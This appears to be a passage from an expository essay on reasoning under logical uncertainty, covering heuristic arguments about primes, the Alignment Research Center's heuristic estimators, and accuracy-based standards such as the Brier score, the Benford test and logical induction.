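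Settling the conjecture looks very hard. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) notes that a refutation would prove NP ≠ coNP, and therefore P ≠ NP. It also shows that, under an extra assumption about translating problems into one another, the conjecture implies a version of itself with a figure as close to 100% as one likes, at least among circuits that lack P. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Neyman suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of set theory can't prove it, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has P by chance.

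The estimate e^(−2^n) is also unproved, since it treats random reversible circuits as if they were completely random rearrangements of their inputs. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba (2026), in *On the pseudorandomness of simple quantum processes*, report that it is still wide open whether any fast test can tell the two apart. A proof that none can would also imply P ≠ NP. An older conjecture was that if simple random steps pass a basic statistical test on the joint outputs for any four inputs, they also pass every fast test. Dujmovic and two other colleagues had already refuted it, and the new paper refutes its quantum counterpart. These counterexamples show that a process can look random in many respects and still have a structure that a fast program can detect, but they use specially designed steps, so they don't show that ordinary random circuits fail.

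Even if every coincidence has a reason, that reason may be hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast algorithm can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. The Center hopes to get around this by watching structure form as a network is trained. It did not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type.

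## Estimating by assuming that unknown relations average out

The estimate of e^(−2^n) for reversible circuits treats their outputs as random, although nobody has proved that they behave that way. Mathematicians routinely make this kind of calculation, which is called a heuristic argument. They include the relations they know about, assume that the unknown ones average out, and calculate a number. A heuristic argument involves no bets, and it often gives a definite answer where nobody has come close to a proof.

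### Another Fermat prime

Fermat's numbers, 2^(2^n) + 1, are prime for n from 0 to 4, and 641 divides the next one. Nobody has proved whether any later one is prime. A typical number N is prime with chance 1/ln N, and the logarithm of a Fermat number is almost exactly 2^n × ln 2, or 0.693 × 2^n. For n = 5 the chance is about 0.045, and it halves each time n goes up by one. The expected number of Fermat primes with n of 5 or more is therefore

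(1/0.693) × (1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128 + ...) = (1/0.693) × (1/16) ≈ 0.09.

So we should expect no more. The argument can cover infinitely many numbers because the chances shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. If they shrank like 1/n, the sum would be infinite, and we would expect infinitely many primes.

But Fermat numbers aren't typical. For n of 2 or more, every prime factor of the nth Fermat number is 1 more than a multiple of 2^(n+2). For n = 5, this excludes every prime below 257. A number with no prime factor below B is about 1.78 × ln B times as likely to be prime as a typical number of its size. With B = 2^(n+2), the chance that the nth Fermat number is prime becomes about 1.78 × (n + 2)/2^n, and the sum from n = 5 onwards becomes roughly 0.9. Taking this one fact about divisors into account therefore raises the estimate about tenfold, and a further Fermat prime now looks more likely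 than not.

The original conclusion holds again once we include computed results. The Fermat numbers for n from 5 to 32 are all composite, and from n = 33 onwards even the corrected sum is only about 0.000000015. The fact about divisors also makes Fermat's early run of primes less impressive. Of the primes up to the square root of 65,537 (the Fermat number for n = 4), only 193 could have divided it.

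### How many pairs of primes

In 1936 Harald Cramér proposed a random model of the primes. The model includes each whole number n with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. Whatever is almost certainly true of the resulting set is probably also true of the primes.

We can use the model to estimate the number of ways to write 1,000,000 as a sum of two primes. For each x up to 500,000, we multiply the chance that x is prime by the chance that 1,000,000 − x is prime, and add up the products. The total is about 3,080, which is about 43% below the true count of 5,402.

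The model goes wrong because it treats x and 1,000,000 − x as unrelated. If x is odd, the other number is odd too. And since 1,000,000 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, neither number is a multiple of 3 only if x leaves remainder 2. As Gowers explains, one can correct the model by first throwing out all numbers with small divisors and then raising the chances of the rest to compensate. Each small prime contributes a factor:

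| Prime | Chance it divides neither number, if they were unrelated | Actual chance | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | × 2 |
| 3 | 4/9 | 1/3 | × 0.75 |
| 5 | 16/25 | 4/5 | × 1.25 |
| 7 | 36/49 | 5/7 | × 0.97 |

The larger primes together reduce the estimate by about another 3%. The overall correction is a factor of about 1.76, which gives an estimate of 5,420, within half a percent of the true count. By the same reasoning, even numbers divisible by 3 should have about twice as many pairs as comparable ones that aren't.

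Gowers gives two reasons why this accuracy is such good evidence for Goldbach's conjecture. First, the tables confirm a much more general claim, that the corrected model describes the primes, and a general claim has more ways to fail. Second, the predictions are precise. Checking that 1,000,000 is a sum of two primes only shows that a count expected to be about 5,420 is not 0. Almost any rival theory of the primes would pass that test, but few would predict the count to within half a percent.

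The model also applies to numbers beyond the tables, where Baker thought checked cases gave little evidence. The checks stop at 4 × 10^18. Every even number just past that limit should be a sum of two primes in more than 10^15 ways, and larger even numbers in even more. In a random model, when the expected count is m, the chance that the count is 0 is roughly e^(−m). The sum of these chances over all unchecked even numbers is less than e^(−10^15).

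Nobody should have that much confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, though, because the figure allows for bad luck but not for a mistake in the model. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) illustrates this with twin primes, which are primes that differ by 2. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, and so infinitely many with probability 1. Accounting for known relations between the two raises the estimate by about 30%. But the same assumption also gives infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, again with probability 1, until someone notices that one number in each pair is even, which leaves 2 and 3 as the only such pair.

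A sensible credence in Goldbach's conjecture therefore falls short of 1 mainly by the credence that the primes obey some unnoticed relation that matters here. The accurate counts make such a relation less likely, but the calculation gives no probability for it.

### Cubes and short intervals

Christiano and his co-authors use Fermat's last theorem to show how badly such an estimate can fail. Suppose someone wants to know whether x³ + y³ = z³ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Fix x and let y run from 1 to x. This gives x sums, all between x³ and 2x³. That range holds x³ whole numbers, of which about 0.26x are cubes. If being a sum has nothing to do with being a cube, the expected number of matches is

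x × 0.26x / x³ = 0.26/x.

The sum of 0.26/x over all x is infinite, so the equation should have infinitely many solutions. They should be very rare, with about one for x up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. A search up to a million finds none. If the estimate were right, the probability of finding none would be 1/e³, or about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive.

In fact there are no solutions. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, so solutions of different sizes are linked, whereas the count treated them as independent. A closer analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

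For fourth powers, the same count gives a 2.8% chance of a solution, and the revisions are much smaller. Checking x = 6 by hand lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Allowing for the fact that any multiple of a solution is also a solution lowers it to 1.4%. Sums and fourth powers both cluster towards the lower end of the range, and accounting for this raises the estimate to 1.7%. Considering the remainders that fourth powers leave when divided by 5 raises it to 2.2%. Ruling out more small cases brings the chance that there is no solution to about 99.99%.

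The count has also been right where a great mathematician was wrong. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power. The naive count predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

So a count that predicts sparse solutions deserves some trust, but less than its probability of 1 suggests, because it gave the same probability for cubes.

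Cramér's model also fails on a question it seems well suited to, the number of primes in a short interval. Near 10^100, the interval from x to x + (ln x)³ contains about 12 million numbers, and the model predicts that 53,000 of them are prime, give or take a few hundred. As x grows, the random variation becomes negligible relative to the prediction, so in the model the ratio of the count to the prediction tends to 1.

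In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that this fails for the real primes. However far out one looks, some intervals of this kind contain at least about half a percent too many primes, and others fall short by a fixed proportion. Small divisors are again the cause. The numbers left after striking out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and so on up to some limit are not spread quite evenly over short intervals. Maier took many intervals, each starting just after a multiple of the product of these small primes, so that all had the same surplus of numbers left. He showed that, on average, these intervals also have a surplus of primes.

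The correction for small divisors therefore belongs in the model from the start. In 1995 Andrew Granville used it to argue that the largest gaps between primes are bigger than Cramér had thought. But corrections need a limit. Christiano and his co-authors point out that if we can require the random set to share any provable property of the primes, we can make the model yield any conclusion. Mathematicians use informal judgement to decide which corrections are fair and which questions the model is suited to.

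### Rules for an estimator

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* proposes to replace this judgement with a program. Its three authors, then at the Alignment Research Center, sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. Only about 30% followed from Cramér's model and 6% from counts like the one for cubes. The rest needed arguments tailored to the particular conjecture, so a list of approved models would not be enough.

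A heuristic estimator is modeled on a proof checker, a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof and accepts or rejects the proof. The estimator reads the definition of a quantity X and any number of arguments about it, then returns a best guess at X. With no arguments, it returns a default. An argument might be a full proof, a partial calculation, or a remark that two parts of X are related. The estimator does not look for arguments itself, so the quality of its guess depends on the arguments people give it.

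The default rests on what they call the presumption of independence. Write E[X] for the average value of X. If nothing is known about how X and Y are related, the estimator assumes that

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y].

Under this assumption, the chance that two events with no known link both happen is the product of their separate chances. For twin primes, this takes the estimate from 1/ln N, the chance that a number near N is prime, to 1/(ln N)². Terence Tao had stated the same rule informally in 2012, along with a second rule that events with a known link should be treated as independent apart from that link.

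Christiano and his co-authors ask for six properties:

- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- Any proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are added.
- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
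- If the arguments give no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of the two estimates.

The second property plays the same role for estimates that additivity plays for credences, but accepting it doesn't require a Dutch book argument. The third replaces logical omniscience with a requirement that a finite reasoner can meet, because a proof constrains the estimate only after someone has supplied it. The two properties about irrelevance and independence are still informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think" precisely enough for a program to use.

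One simple estimator that fails takes the midpoint between the best bounds that anyone has proved. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, and their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The estimator gives 1/2 for each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the estimates should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

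### Squares with a negative average

The best candidate in the 2022 paper tracks the average of each quantity and how some quantities vary together, and sets every relation it isn't tracking to zero. It has all the properties except respect for proofs, which it lacks because it can estimate that a square is negative on average.

Suppose X, Y and Z each have average 0, and their squares have average 1. Someone has pointed out that E[XY] and E[YZ] are both 0.9, but nobody has worked out E[XZ]. Multiplying out the square gives

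E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 2E[XZ] = −1.2 + 2E[XZ].

If the estimator treats X and Z as unrelated, E[XZ] is 0 and the square averages −1.2, which is impossible. This is a mistake, because X and Z are both closely tied to Y. If they are related only through Y, as Tao's second rule would suggest, E[XZ] is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the square averages 0.42.

This repair works when only pairs of quantities are involved. Similar contradictions arise for relations among six quantities at a time, and Christiano and his co-authors know of no way to repair those without an exponential amount of computation. Simply replacing negative estimates of squares with 0 discards whatever went into the estimates and breaks the rule for sums.

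We also can't require every argument to improve the estimate, because a correct proof can make it worse. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to favour either value, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. If someone proves that A = 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true total is −1, and the original estimate was closer. That is bad luck, but an opponent can cause it deliberately by choosing which terms to reveal. Take an infinite sum of terms like ±1/x^(2/3), with signs that follow no pattern. The sum almost certainly settles down to a finite value, but an opponent can push the estimate as high as they like by revealing only positive terms, or as low as they like by revealing only negative ones.

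This is the weakness of the reasoner who conditions on whatever theorem turns up. Letting two sides take turns presenting arguments doesn't always help. If a third of the terms in a sum are +2 and the rest are −1, the side arguing for a high total raises the estimate more on each turn than the other side lowers it, so the estimate grows without limit. Correcting for this would require considering why someone chose these arguments, which an estimator of this kind cannot do. The authors think the problem is confined to badly behaved quantities, and say it would call the whole project into question if it also affected ordinary ones.

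### Errors that one could have predicted

Even for honest arguments, the six properties might not single out a good estimator. Eric Neyman later found a method that satisfies the rules for sums and for proofs when the task is to estimate how often a logical circuit outputs 1. The method treats the rules as constraints and solves them. But its estimates change when someone adds an argument that contains no information.

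*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information, each digit has an average of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90. After all twenty proofs, the estimate is 78, the correct sum.

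Before reading the first proof, one knows that the estimate will probably change, but not in which direction. If one knew the direction, one should already have changed the estimate. In general, the present estimate of a quantity should equal the present estimate of what it will be after more arguments. A stronger condition is that the error in estimating one quantity should not be predictable from the estimate of any other quantity based on the same arguments.

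This resembles immunity to losing bets, though it doesn't mention money. Anyone who can tell that a price is too low can profit by buying, and a logical inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can keep doing this. But a logical inductor comes to trust a kind of argument only after such arguments have led to good predictions, whereas a heuristic estimator is supposed to respond to the argument itself. The 2022 paper notes that showing a logical inductor the N/(ln N)² argument for the twin prime conjecture would not raise its credence in the conjecture, though it might eventually learn to rely on such arguments.

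The requirement is hard to use. An estimator could cheat by detecting when a question is about its own later estimate and repeating its present one. It might then meet the requirement perfectly while handling every other question badly. And since the requirement concerns estimates of the estimator's own output, it doesn't help anyone decide what the answer to a simple question should be.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a version that doesn't refer to the estimator. It starts with a collection of similar problems, a probability for each, and some feature of the problems that is easy to calculate. The errors should be uncorrelated with that feature across the collection. For example, a rule that gives every number between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 a 7% chance of being prime is right on average, but anyone who looks at the last digit can predict its errors. A rule that takes the last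 digit into account removes this pattern, but its errors still depend on whether the number is divisible by 3.

On this account, an estimator is better if its errors remain unpredictable to someone who looks at more features. The paper proves that the errors are uncorrelated with a feature exactly when adding a multiple of that feature to the estimates would not reduce their average squared error. In this form, then, "no errors one could have predicted" is itself a standard of accuracy, which requires only that certain easy improvements are no longer possible.

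They nevertheless rejected this version, partly because it makes combining arguments too hard. One of their test problems is a sum with a term for every way of dividing n quantities into pairs. For 20 quantities, the sum has 654,729,075 terms. An argument may add up some large, well-organised part of the sum. They prove that counting the terms two such arguments share is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a 3-SAT problem, and combining the arguments with the best possible weights requires that count.

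Their other test problem concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is difficult to calculate for large tables. For a table with 6 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 1 in the bottom row, it is 6 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 12. Three presumptions of independence give three estimates:

- From the row totals, ½ × 8 × 4 = 16.
- From the column totals, ½ × 9 × 3 = 13.5.
- From the grand total, 12²/8 = 18.

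A natural estimate starts with 18 and corrects it once for the rows and once for the columns, which gives 18 × (16/18) × (13.5/18) = 12. This is exactly right for this table, and the method gives a sensible estimate for any table without negative entries, as long as the entries aren't all zero. But the paper identifies no natural collection of tables on which the method passes the test of uncorrelated errors. A weighted sum of the three estimates does pass, but it sometimes gives a negative permanent for a table without negative entries.

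Christiano and colleagues' deepest objection is that the choice of a collection of problems seems arbitrary. MacFie's theory had the same weakness. Christiano and colleagues wanted the best guess given a state of knowledge, whatever problem it concerns. They still believe a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable in some sense, but they had no definition that satisfied them.

The principle is arguably incomplete rather than wrong, because it doesn't specify who is predicting the errors, from what information, or with how much computation. If all three are left open, only an estimator that is always right has no predictable errors, so the principle again requires logical omniscience. If the predictor may use only the arguments already supplied, a limited reasoner could satisfy the principle, but the principle alone could not rule out an estimator that draws too little from those arguments.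 The requirement to respect proofs has to help rule out such estimators. The paper leaves open whether the new conditions add anything to the rules for sums and proofs, or whether a simple trick could make any estimator that already obeys those rules satisfy the new conditions too.

### Competing with random samples

The programme has since adopted a more practical test, the Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle, which *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains. One can estimate an average by trying random cases. According to the principle, for any type of computation there is a method that does at least as well by analysing how the computation works, without assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's research, calls this a conjecture. It grew out of attempts to estimate how often a neural network does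 something extremely rare, where random sampling is of little use because the samples usually contain no instance.

The difference between the two methods is clearest in an example from number theory. Each number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone wants to estimate the average value for the numbers up to 2^30, checks 1,000 of them at random, and finds 480 with the value +1 and 520 with −1, a total of −40. A pollster would estimate the average at −40/1,000, or −0.04. The Center's method is to presume that the values average 0 and that one value gives no information about another. The 1,000 results then change only their own part of the total, so the estimate is −40/2^30, almost exactly 0.

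Here the presumption is much better than the poll. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude in November 2026, implies that the total for the numbers up to N never grows much faster than √N. When N is 2^30, √N is 32,768, an average of about 0.00003 per number. But if the values had a hidden bias, the poll would eventually reveal it, while the presumption would keep giving nearly 0 until someone explained where the bias came from. The Center accepts this but maintains, again by the no-coincidence principle, that whenever such an estimate fails there is a further argument that would correct it.

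By 2026 the Center had a method of this kind for multilayer perceptrons, which are simple neural networks built in layers. The method uses only a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, and it is more efficient than sampling. It descends from the 2022 procedure that produced negative estimates for squares. A negative estimate is less of a problem under the new test, which measures only how large the errors are for a given amount of computing.

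That test again depends on a collection of problems, because it averages errors over networks with random weights. The 2024 paper rejected accuracy over a collection as a definition of good estimation, but the Center now uses such accuracy to judge estimators. Random networks are at least a natural collection to choose. But a trained network is no more typical of random networks than a Fermat number is of numbers its size, so the method needs arguments about the trained network's particular structure before anyone can expect the unknown relations to average out.

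## Judging credences by accuracy and calibration

The Alignment Research Center now ranks its estimators by the size of their errors for a given amount of computing. Credences can be judged in the same way, on the view that good credences are those close to the truth. This standard doesn't involve betting, but it requires a way to measure distance from the truth.

### The Brier score

Scoring a credence by its plain difference from the truth value has the same flaw as the rate of incoherence, since someone with credence 1/46 that a number is prime expects a better score from announcing 0 than from announcing 1/46. Squaring the difference, as in the penalties for MacFie's rules, solves this problem. Statisticians call the squared difference the Brier score, and lower is better. A credence of 0.6 scores 0.4² = 0.16 if the statement is true and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is false.

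Suppose a person's actual credence is p and they announce x. The score they expect is

p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = p(1 − p) + (x − p)².

Only the last term depends on x, and it is smallest when x = p. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule. A person with credence 1/46 expects a score of 0.0213 from announcing 1/46 and 0.0217 from announcing 0.

Scores on one or two statements can still mislead. Careful credences of 1/46 for 2^67 − 1 and 1/62 for 2^89 − 1 score about 0.97 in total, worse than the 0.52 for a careless 0.6 on both, because 2^89 − 1 happens to be prime. But among typical numbers the size of 2^67 − 1, of which one in 46 is prime, a credence of 1/46 scores 0.021 on average, while 0.6 scores 0.356.

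### The accuracy argument for coherence

We can detect incoherence without averaging any scores. Someone with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A scores 0.16 on one statement and 0.36 on the other, a total of 0.52 whichever is true. Credences of 0.5 in each would have scored 0.50 either way, so this person could have been more accurate without knowing anything about A.

Pettigrew credits this type of argument to James Joyce, who published it in 1998. It works for every continuous proper scoring rule, provided the total score is the sum of the scores on the separate statements. Joel Predd and colleagues proved that some other set of credences is more accurate in every possible case exactly when the person's own credences are not a weighted average of the possible truth values. For A and not-A, the possible truth values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two numbers in any weighted average of these add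 up to 1, so (0.6, 0.6), which adds up to 1.2, is not one.

De Finetti had already proved that a Dutch book exists under the same condition, so both arguments rule out the same credences. With the Brier score, the changes that improve the credences also determine the bets. The better credences are lower by 0.1 each, so a bookmaker sells the person a tenth of a ticket on each of A and not-A. The person pays 0.12 and collects 0.10.

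The accuracy argument also leads to logical omniscience, because a theorem is true in every logically possible case and so every weighted average of its possible truth values is 1. A credence of 1/46 that 2^67 − 1 is prime has a squared error of about 0.0005 in every logically possible case, while a credence of 0 has none.

### Counting only the cases still open

Pettigrew avoids this conclusion by asking which cases ought to count. If only the actual world counted, any choice that turned out not to be the best would be irrational, such as a bet on a losing horse. It would also be unfair to count only the cases that are possible given the facts about who is who. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, but a person who has never learned this can reasonably allow for a world in which only one of them was a protégé of Ella Baker. Likewise, someone who has not worked out a theorem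 can reasonably allow for a world in which it is false. Pettigrew therefore counts the cases that the person has not ruled out, as Hacking did for bets. A person can rule out a case by observation or reasoning, whether or not this amounts to knowledge.

Suppose someone has credence 0.5 that 7 divides an unfamiliar number N, 0.4 that 13 divides it, and 0.3 that N shares a factor greater than 1 with 91. If they have not noticed that 91 = 7 × 13, all eight combinations of true and false seem possible to them, and no other credences are more accurate in all eight. Once they notice, only four combinations remain, and a credence of 0.4 in each claim is more accurate in all four.

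| 7 divides N | 13 divides N | N shares a factor with 91 | Score at 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | Score at 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| true | false | true | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| false | true | true | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| false | false | false | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Before the discovery, for all the person knew, N might have been divisible by 7 while sharing no factor with 91. In that case, if 13 did not divide N, the original credences would have scored 0.50 and the new ones 0.68. After the discovery, the third credence has to be at least as high as each of the other two and no higher than their sum. If the person also learns that N is a positive number below 91, then 7 and 13 can't both divide it, and the third credence must equal the sum.

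Garber's reasoner could learn an entailment only if they already had a credence in it. Pettigrew also covers a person who had never considered whether 91 = 7 × 13. This person spreads their credence over the eight combinations in any way that fits the three original credences, then deletes four combinations and scales up their credences in the rest. Many ways of spreading it fit, so many answers are acceptable.

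Dogramaci suspected that nobody could break rules like these. Pettigrew replies that ruling out cases and setting credences are separate processes. For example, a logic teacher who has proved a formula many times has ruled out its being false, but breaks the rule if some lapse leaves them with credence 0.5 in it.

Pettigrew uses a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good to criticise people who never bother to think. According to the theorem, a person never expects free information to make their decisions worse. The same holds for accuracy. Someone with credence p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p) now and 0 once they know the answer, so they expect to gain p(1 − p) by finding out. For a credence of 0.6 that 91 is prime, the gain is 0.24, and finding out takes one short division. For a credence of 1/10 about a remote digit of π, the gain is 0.09, and the calculation is infeasible. How much effort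 a given gain is worth depends on how much the person values accuracy. A being that could think without effort would have to be logically omniscient, though experiments might still take it effort.

Like Elga and Rayo's proposal, this one relies on the person's present credences. Someone with credence 0.99 that 91 is prime expects to gain only 0.01 by checking, so the proposal gives confidently mistaken people the least reason to check, even though they most need to.

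Pettigrew's rules, like Dogramaci's, allow someone who has ruled out neither answer a credence of either 1/46 or 0.6 for 2^67 − 1. Ranking these credences requires a standard that applies to many statements together.

### Leading digits that nobody will compute

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposes a minimum standard for programs that assign credences quickly. The standard uses a sequence of numbers, written 3 ↑ⁿ 3, that starts with 3³ = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The third number is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^...)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it. Nobody is likely to ever find out its first digit.

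All these numbers are powers of 3. Many natural collections of numbers follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is d with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 0.301 for a 1. The powers of 3 provably follow this law, and 6 of the first 20 begin with a 1. The towers are a very sparse selection of these powers and might behave differently, but without a way to compute their digits, 0.301 seems to be the only reasonable credence.

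The Benford test applies to a program that receives the number of a sentence in a fixed list and must return a credence within a time limit that depends on that number. The program passes if its credence in "the first digit of 3 ↑ⁿ 3 is a 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows.

A program can pass by having 0.301 written into it, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out. They therefore generalise the test to "irreducible patterns". These are infinite collections of sentences, each provable or refutable, that a program can recognise within a time limit. A collection has probability p if no program can quickly pick out a part of it where truths are noticeably more or less common than p. More exactly, take any program that is k bits long and consider the first m sentences it picks, for any m of 3 or more. The share of provable ones must differ from p by less than

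c × k × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is the same for all programs and all m. Independent tosses of a biased coin would almost certainly stay within such a margin. Longer programs get a wider one, because a long program can have a list of favourable cases written into it. The generalised test requires the credences to approach p on every irreducible pattern with probability p. Whether the sentences about towers form such a pattern is itself a conjecture.

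Garrabrant and colleagues give a program that passes by searching for a reference class. To assess 0.3 as a credence in a sentence, the program goes through possible objections, each a short rule that selects a group of sentences including this one. For each objection, it tries simple classes that also include the sentence, and checks what fraction of the sentences in both the group and the class are true, counting only those it has had time to settle. An objection is strong if this fraction is far from 0.3 for every simple class. The program returns the credence whose strongest objection is weakest.

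They left open whether any program could pass this test and also have credences that converge to coherent values. The following year, *Logical Induction* described credences that do converge to coherent values and come to match similar frequencies.

### The least error that a fast program can reach

The Benford test applies only where a fixed frequency is the best available answer. Kosoy and Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, also cover questions that a person can partly work out. In their opening example, a friend sees the number 7614829 on a licence plate and offers odds of ten to one that it is composite. About 6.3% of numbers that size are prime. Since 2, 3 and 5 don't divide this one, the chance rises by a factor of 2 × 3/2 × 5/4, to a little under a quarter. Any credence above 1/11 makes the bet worth taking. (The friend wins, because the number is 271 × 28,099.)

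Their definition starts with a probability distribution over questions of each size k. Let f(x) be 1 if the answer to question x is yes and 0 if it is no. A program P, which runs in time polynomial in k, is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other such program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))² + ε(k),

where ε(k) eventually drops below 1/k, 1/k² and every other inverse power of k. In other words, no fast program has a noticeably better average Brier score on large questions. Other versions of the definition allow a larger ε, or give the programs random bits and "advice", a short string that depends on k but not on the question.

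The best fast program may be one that always answers 1/2. Suppose a function scrambles strings of bits, never sends two strings to the same result, and is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given a scrambled string, a program must give a credence that a certain selection of the original bits contains an odd number of 1s. The scrambled string determines the answer, but no fast program can do noticeably better than a constant credence of 1/2, which scores 0.25.

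Kosoy and Appel derive close counterparts of the laws of probability from this definition. For example, if two properties exclude each other, adding their estimates gives a good estimate for "one or the other". Additivity therefore follows from accuracy, without an argument about losing bets.

Proving that a program is optimal is usually hard, because it requires showing that no fast program does better. For some problems, though, a program can generate questions together with their answers. Kosoy and Appel construct an estimator for these problems that is optimal under a looser allowance for error. The estimator generates a set of solved questions, runs every sufficiently short program on them for a limited time, and answers the new question with the program that had the lowest average Brier score. A mathematician does something similar when trusting the rules of thumb that have done best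 on solved problems.

### What a bettor gains from a bias

Neither of these definitions mentions money, but it is easy to find bets behind them. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in every statement of a class, and only 60% of the statements are true. A bettor who can recognise the class sells this person a ticket on each statement for 0.90 and pays out 0.60 on average, gaining 0.30 per ticket. The person's average Brier score is

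0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33,

while a credence of 0.6 would have averaged 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the square of the bettor's gain.

Kosoy and Appel prove a general version. They define a second kind of estimator, which they call inexploitable, using adversaries. An adversary is a fast program S that takes the question and the credence as input and returns a number of limited size. For every adversary, the average of (P(x) − f(x)) × S must be close to 0. This product is the profit from selling S tickets at the price P(x), where a negative S means buying.

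If S never exceeds one ticket per question and gains g on average, then lowering each credence by g × S improves the average Brier score by at least g². The improved program needs a little advice specifying how large a correction to make. So if no fast program can improve the score by more than 0.0001, no fast bettor can gain more than 0.01 per question on average. Conversely, if a rival program Q has a better score by some amount, selling P − Q tickets on each question earns at least half that amount on average. For averages over a class of questions, minimizing error and being safe from fast bettors are nearly the same requirement.

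Even the Brier score can be interpreted in terms of bets. Suppose someone offers a ticket that pays 1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false, at a random price between 0 and 1. A person with credence 0.6 buys if the price is below 0.60. If the statement is false, the person buys 60% of the time at an average price of 0.30, for an average loss of 0.18. If it is true, the person refuses 40% of the time and misses an average profit of 0.20 each time, or 0.08 overall. These losses are half the Brier scores of 0.36 and 0.16. The score therefore measures how much a person loses, compared with someone who knows the answer, when prices are random instead of chosen by an opponent.

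*Logical Induction* starts from bets and derives calibration from them. Suppose a logical inductor assigns credences near 0.8 to infinitely many statements in a quickly generated series of decidable statements. If the frequency of truths among those statements converges, it converges to about 0.8, because otherwise some trader could exploit the difference. Either starting point works mathematically, but accuracy seems more basic as an explanation here. The bettor gains 0.30 per ticket only because 40% of the statements are false, and a credence of 0.9 would be just as far off if nobody were betting.

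But observed frequencies can make credences look bad even when a bettor couldn't exploit them. *Logical Induction* describes statements that come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster depends on a different remote digit of π, and its statements are all true if that digit is even and all false if it is odd. Someone who can't compute these digits should have credence 0.5 in every statement. The tenth cluster contains a billion statements, about nine times as many as all the earlier clusters together. After it, at least 90% of the statements so far have turned out the same way, so credences of 0.5 look badly calibrated. If a later cluster turned out the opposite way, they would look just as bad in the other direction. A bettor can't profit from these swings without predicting the next digit.

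For sequences like this, a logical inductor's average credence is guaranteed to come close to the frequency of truths repeatedly, but not to stay close. The guarantee is stronger when a fast program can determine whether each statement is true before the inductor has to judge the next. Checking one statement from each cluster, with enough time between statements, would then reveal no lasting bias.

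### Always reporting the base rate

Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Barak notes that an observer could ignore the network and give every point the same credence of being in the clique, 91/10,000 in the example with 10,000 points. Averaged over all the networks, this credence matches the true frequency. *Logical Induction* mentions another trick. If someone gave credence 0.8 to 100 statements and only 70 are true, they can also give 0.8 to 50 statements that they know to be true. Then 120 of the 150 statements are true, which is exactly 80%.

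Scoring rules penalise both tricks. Each of the 50 known truths adds 0.04 to the penalty when it could have added nothing. To see how scoring rules penalise the first trick, suppose a quick check divides 100 statements, 60 of them true, into two groups of 50, with 45 truths in the first group and 15 in the second.

| Credence in the first group | Credence in the second group | Calibrated? | Average Brier score |
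|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | no | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | yes | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | yes | 0.15 |

The person who always says 0.6 is as well calibrated as the one who says 0.9 and 0.3, but scores much worse. Their average scores are 0.24 and 0.15, where lower is better, and the difference of 0.09 comes from telling the groups apart. The overconfident person who says 1 and 0 also tells the groups apart, and still beats the first person with a score of 0.20, despite a penalty of 0.05 for miscalibration within the groups.

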